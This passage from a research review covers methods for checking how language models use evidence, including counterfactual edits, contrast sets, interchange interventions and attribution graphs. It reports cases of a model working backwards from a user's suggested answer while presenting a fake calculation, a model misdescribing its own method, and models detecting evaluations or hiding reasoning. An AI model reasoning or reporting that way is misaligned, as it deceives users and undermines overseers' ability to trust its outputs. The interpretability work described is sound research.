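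They then built a test that is hard to pass without the right evidence. They kept each question but replaced the relevant object in the model's input, for example turning a cat into a dog, so that the correct answer changed. The standard model got only 16.3% right. It relied on the relevant objects for 27.3% of the questions and answered more than half of those wrongly.

Training on corrected objects raised accuracy to 64.4%, and 93% of the answers that relied on the relevant objects were now right. This training only ensured that the relevant objects appeared correctly in the data, so that using them reliably led to the right answer. It did not penalize the model for using the wrong regions. For this task, better data improved both the choice of evidence and its use. But naming an animal takes little reasoning once the model has found it, so this result is weak evidence about tasks such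 as comparing two dates.

### Rewards for using evidence

The networks in these experiments are small and old by current standards, but the main lesson applies to rewards for language models. With reinforcement learning, a developer can also add a reward whenever a model uses the marked passage. This is an obvious thing to try, because search agents rewarded for correct answers cite no more faithfully than the model they were trained from.

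The effect would depend on what the training rewards. If the model only has to name the marked passage to earn the reward, it can answer from memory and then name the passage. If its answer must also change when the passage is removed, the model has to depend on the passage, but it could still earn the full reward while reasoning incorrectly, for example by comparing only the last two digits of each year.

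Attributing an improvement in accuracy to the marked passages would require the same control that Shrestha and colleagues used. A developer could train one model with rewards for the marked passages, a second with equally frequent rewards for randomly chosen passages, and a third with no reward for evidence. If the first two improve equally over the third, the marks did not cause the improvement. If the second is less accurate than the third, the random rewards reduced accuracy, and the effect of the marks should be measured by comparing the first model with the third.

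## Which tests can show how a model used the evidence?

Researchers can test how a model uses the evidence by editing the input or by replacing the model's internal values. Editing the input takes little work and can reveal that the model follows a wrong rule, but a model that passes may still follow a wrong rule that nobody tested for. Replacing internal values can show that a model follows particular steps, but it takes far more work, and several sets of steps may fit the results.

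### Editing the birth dates

A counterfactual edit changes the evidence so that the correct answer changes in a known way. Researchers should combine it with edits that don't change the correct answer, because otherwise a model could pass by changing its answer after every edit.

In the birth-date question, Anna was born on 3 May 1899 and Carl on 20 June 1903. Swapping the dates should change the answer to "Carl". Moving both dates ten years later, to 1909 and 1913, should leave it as "Anna". If both people have the same date, neither was born first. The table shows how five rules would answer. The last column swaps only the days of the month, so Anna was born on 20 May 1899 and Carl on 3 June 1903.

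| Rule | Original | Dates swapped | Both ten years later | Same date | Days swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier full date (correct) | Anna | Carl | Anna | Neither | Anna |
| Later full date | Carl | Anna | Carl | Neither | Carl |
| More famous name | Anna | Anna | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| Lower last two digits of the year | Carl | Anna | Anna | Neither | Carl |
| Lower day of the month | Anna | Carl | Anna | Neither | Carl |

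Swapping the dates exposes the model that answers by fame. Moving both dates exposes the model that compares the last two digits, because its answer changes although Anna is still older. The model that compares days of the month passes every test except the last. A model that compared only the years would pass all of them and fail only on people born in the same year. Each edit rules out only particular rules, so the tests may miss a rule the tester didn't suspect.

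If the question forces the model to name someone, the same-date version can reveal a bias. The dates no longer support either answer, so a model that keeps choosing the more famous name, or the name that comes first, may also be giving that cue some weight in its other answers.

Edits need care because a passage may state the same fact twice. If it also says that Anna was four years older than Carl, swapping the dates makes the passage contradict itself, and a model that reasons correctly could base its answer on either statement.

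Even simple edits can expose serious faults. In *TRACE*, when an edit to a recording changed the correct answer, models changed their own answers less than half the time. Edits also reveal more than the test Trivedi and colleagues used, which withheld a fact. Withholding a fact shows whether a model needs it, but not what the model does with it.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned such edits into a standard way of testing models. Specialists, usually the people who had built the dataset, made small edits to examples from ten test sets, usually changing the correct answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The specialists did not look for edits that a particular model got wrong, since that would have tailored the test to that model's quirks.

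The main score is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right. This is much stricter than accuracy. A model that guesses randomly between two names is right half the time, but it answers an original and its three edited versions correctly only one time in sixteen on average.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
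| Putting two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Reading questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The scores are out of 100, but the tasks use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The reading questions, from a dataset called DROP, closely resemble the birth-date question. Many ask which of two events in a war happened first, and the passage usually mentions the events in the order they happened. A model could therefore do well by choosing whichever event the passage mentions first. To test for this, Gardner and colleagues reordered the events in the question or in the passage, or swapped their dates. The model scored 47.3 on these reordered questions, compared with 67.5 on questions that needed extra reasoning steps.

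The last row of the table shows how a low consistency score can help identify the faulty rule. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The model almost never changed its choice when the end of the phrase changed, so it seems to have based its choice on the words "demanded talks with" alone.

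The edited examples might have been harder than the originals. To check this, the researchers answered questions from four of the datasets themselves, and they scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples. DROP was not among the four, so this is only indirect evidence that its edited questions were fair. All the models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

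Contrast sets take fairly little time to write. Most edits took one to three minutes, or between 17 and 50 hours for 1,000 examples. But Gardner and colleagues stress that the sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model's rule is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### New data

Testing a model on new data can catch mistakes that no one anticipated. More examples collected in the same way as the original data won't help much, because they tend to contain the same shortcuts. For the birth-date question, useful new data might include people born in other centuries, dates in other formats, and passages that introduce the younger person first.

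However, a failure on new data can be hard to interpret. One of the models Ho and colleagues tested could subtract years but not full dates. It may have learned a rule that works only for years, or it may have had trouble reading the longer format. Changing one thing at a time would make it easier to tell which.

### Replacing one value inside the model

Behavioural tests can't distinguish two models that give the same answer to every question. One might compare the birth years directly, while the other subtracts them and checks whether the result is positive. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the steps between question and answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that identifying the concepts a model represents is not enough, because a list of concepts would not show how the model combines them.

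Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test a proposed algorithm by replacing a model's intermediate values. For the birth-date question, the procedure would be:

1. Propose an algorithm with named intermediate values. For example, find Anna's birth year, $A$, find Carl's, $B$, and answer "Anna" if $A<B$.
2. Choose a location in the network, $L$, that might hold $A$, such as the vector at the end of Anna's birth date in a middle layer.
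3. Run the model on the original passage, where the years are 1899 and 1903, and on a second passage where Anna was born in 1910 and Carl in 1920. Keep the days and months the same.
4. Run the original passage again, but replace the state at $L$ with the state from the second passage.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. It now compares 1910 with 1903, so it predicts "Carl".

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The model's answer to both unaltered passages is "Anna", so "Carl" can't have been copied from either run. Suppose the model does compare the years. Its output then depends on what the replaced state contains:

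| What the state at $L$ holds | What the model compares after the replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's birth year | 1910 and 1903 | Carl |
| Both birth years | 1910 and 1920 | Anna |
| The result of the comparison | Nothing further | Anna |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1899 and 1903 | Anna |

A model that compares days of the month would also answer "Anna" wherever the researcher made the replacement, because the days are the same in both passages.

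One success could be luck, so the researcher repeats the test with many pairs of passages. If $C$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network, $b$ is the original input and $s$ is the source of the replacement, the algorithm fits perfectly when

$$C^{A\leftarrow s}(b)=N^{L\leftarrow s}(b)\quad\text{for all } b \text{ and } s$$

The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its intermediate values have the same effects as the network's states. In practice the fit is rarely perfect, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures it by the share of interventions whose results match the algorithm's predictions. This share can be misleading if the algorithm predicts that most interventions will not change the answer. If it predicts a change in only 20% of cases, a location with no effect will score 80%. Researchers should therefore report results separately for the cases with a predicted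 change, and compare the chosen location with others, much as Shrestha and colleagues compared human marks with random ones.

Interchange interventions can distinguish parts of a computation that have identical attributions. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a small network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by first computing 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. Both subtotals are 7, so integrated gradients gives each a score of 7. An interchange intervention replaces one subtotal with its value from a run on different inputs, such as 1, 1, 5 and 2. Replacing the first subtotal changes the output to 2 + 7 = 9, while replacing the second leaves it at 14. The results show which inputs went into each subtotal.

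Tests that replace an internal value can also show whether the model uses it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model trained to read a value from a network's internal state. Geiger and colleagues describe a network in which one unit holds the exact sum of two inputs but has no connection to the output. A probe would find the sum, but replacing that unit's value would not change the output.

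### A million replacements in BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied their method to models that decide how two sentences are related. In one pair, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm works out how the matching phrases are related and combines the results step by step. BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, and an older recurrent network got 46.3%.

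The researchers took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs for each replacement. For each intermediate value, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every replacement gave the predicted answer. These groups were much larger for BERT than for the recurrent network, so BERT had at least partly learned the algorithm. Probes detected the relationship between the objects of the two sentences at almost every location tested in BERT, but interventions revealed an effect on the answer at only a few.

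The results support the algorithm only for the examples in those groups, which the researchers selected because they fitted it. The researchers also tested each intermediate value separately, not the whole algorithm at once. BERT's training had included the correct relationship for each pair of phrases. Without those labels, its accuracy fell to 54.5%, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained only on final answers would learn the same steps.

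Computing time is another obstacle. Testing 14 intermediate values in each of 11 layers took an average of 1.15 hours per combination, or about 177 hours in total, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

A failed test may mean only that the researcher looked in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that answers every question correctly but fails some interchange interventions at the proposed locations. Developers can also use the test as a training goal. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks so that interventions on their internal states have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. This directly trains how the model combines its inputs, unlike a penalty for using the wrong ones.

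### How a language model adds

Interchange interventions need a proposed algorithm, but researchers may not have a good guess for a large language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to look for candidate algorithms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

The researchers first trained a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million features. A feature is a component that is usually inactive and often responds to something people can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the output. Because the replacement is approximate, the researchers treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in the original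 model.

When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main pathways. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

In this case, the model used the right evidence, gave the right answer and described a correct method, but it had used a different one. The two methods should fail in different ways. If the model's estimate had been 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is ten less than the correct answer. A model that adds this way should therefore tend to make errors of exactly ten, and a researcher could check for them using only the model's answers.

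Lindsey and colleagues found that the same addition features were active when the model predicted the year in an academic citation. The citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model used the feature to calculate the last digit and had not simply memorised the year.

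"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also tested whether the model connects two facts when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento, as expected if the model first identifies the state and then its capital. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was connecting the facts and using a shortcut at the same time.

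In another case, a user suggested that the answer to a problem was 4. The model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and then multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, and 0.8 times 5 is 4. Its written solution looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. In a simple behavioural test that supported this finding, the researchers changed the suggested answer, and the model's solution changed to match. On an easier problem, involving the square root of 64, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

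### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model did. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph might show how a model used two birth dates, but it can't show why the model attended to them.

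Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines how a model's attention patterns form. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 129 questions with two possible answers. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm interacted with features linked to refusal, which reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. The researchers found where the model had stopped attending and much of the reason why, although Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

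### Detecting wrong steps

Interpreting each graph by hand is slow, so *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise wrong reasoning steps from the overall properties of each step's graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected. The paper uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and makes a separate graph for every step the model writes.

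In the table, the ranking score is the percent chance that the classifier rates a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would give 50. The false alarms figure is the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | Ranking score | Best other method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79.2% |
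| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37.1% |
| School mathematics | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 79.6% |

The graphs contain information that simpler methods miss, but the classifier is far from a practical check on reasoning. Out of 1,000 steps in school mathematics, about 66 are wrong. The classifier would catch 63 of them but also flag 744 correct steps, so only about 8% of the flagged steps would be wrong, barely more than the 6.6% of all steps that are wrong.

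The classifier also transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on school mathematics, below the best simpler method. After training on school mathematics, it scored 45.8 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together mostly solved this, but that requires labelled errors from each task. The classifier seems to learn what mistakes look like in a particular kind of problem, not a general sign of bad reasoning.

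A flagged graph can sometimes lead to the cause of an error. In one case, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active multiplication feature and switched it off. The model then added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. These two selected cases show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they would work. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a scientific instrument that needs too much computing power for everyday use.

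### Several algorithms can fit

Even successful interventions may not identify a single algorithm. Suppose a researcher finds a location that seems to hold the difference between the birth years, 1903 − 1899 = 4. Replacing that value with −10, from a passage where Carl was born ten years before Anna, changes the answer to "Carl". But the answer would also change if the location held only the result of the comparison, "Anna is older" or "Carl is older". To tell which it holds, the researcher would have to ask a question that needs the number, such as how many years separate them, and the model might use a different algorithm for that question.

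In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the usual standards. Different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour on their own, the same part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the intervention tests.

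The problem gets worse if researchers allow complicated translations between a network's states and an algorithm's values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that such a translation can meet the formal definition of causal abstraction but be too entangled to provide much insight into the network. If the translation has to compare the birth years, finding the answer in the network is very little evidence that the network compared them.

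Interventions can still be useful when they leave more than one explanation for the model's behavior. If the explanations left are two algorithms that both compare full dates correctly, either may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether the model's reasoning is sound. The ambiguity matters when one of the remaining explanations is a faulty rule that would fail on some untested input.

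### States the model never enters

An intervention can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. In the birth-date example, the researcher replaces 1899 with 1910 at one location inside the model, but the model may have already copied the original year to another layer or to the position of a comma. It then contains two different birth years for Anna. If it still answers "Anna", it may be using the other copy. If it gives a strange answer, the conflict between the two years may be the cause. Editing the passage avoids this problem because the model processes the new date from the beginning.

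Lindsey and colleagues often suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity, which is outside their normal range. When they studied why models invent facts, they needed quite strong interventions to produce interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Smaller changes, or replacement values taken from similar real inputs, give more convincing evidence of what the model normally does.

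### Are behavioural tests enough?

Two leading interpretability teams no longer make complete accounts of neural networks their main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved from that long-term aim to work that could help safety within 18 months, partly because researchers increasingly need to catch and explain misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some researchers still see good prospects for detailed accounts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models, and that earlier networks looked tangled largely because of fixable design problems. If so, full accounts may become easier to build, but researchers would still have to work out how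 the neurons combine.

Many purposes don't require a full account of how a model used the evidence. Suppose an archive wants a model to compare birth dates in its records. If the model gets 3,000 randomly chosen pairs right, the archive can be about 95% confident that the error rate on such records is below 0.1%, whatever the model is doing internally. A model that compared days of the month would fail almost immediately. One that compared only years would take longer to catch, but it would still make about 15 errors in 3,000 pairs if the births were spread evenly over a century and it guessed whenever the years matched.

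This guarantee holds only while the records stay the same. For example, the model that compares the last two digits of the years would start to fail once an archive of twentieth-century births added people born in 1899. Understanding the computation is most useful when developers can't test the inputs that matter, or when a rare error would do serious harm.

Behavioural tests also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about DeepMind's change of direction, begins with a case of evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. Lindsey raises the related concern that the outputs and written reasoning of more capable models may reveal less of what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.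 Tests that edit the evidence don't rely on written reasoning, so they would still work on such a model unless it behaves differently when it detects the edits.

Another option is to move the computation out of the model. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a small program as a graph, which a computer then runs to get the answer. For the birth-date question, the graph would contain the two dates and a comparison. Anyone could check that it compares full dates and picks the earlier one, and could run it on other pairs of dates. The model could still copy a date wrongly, or decide on an answer first and write a graph that produces it, so testing the model on edited passages would still be useful.
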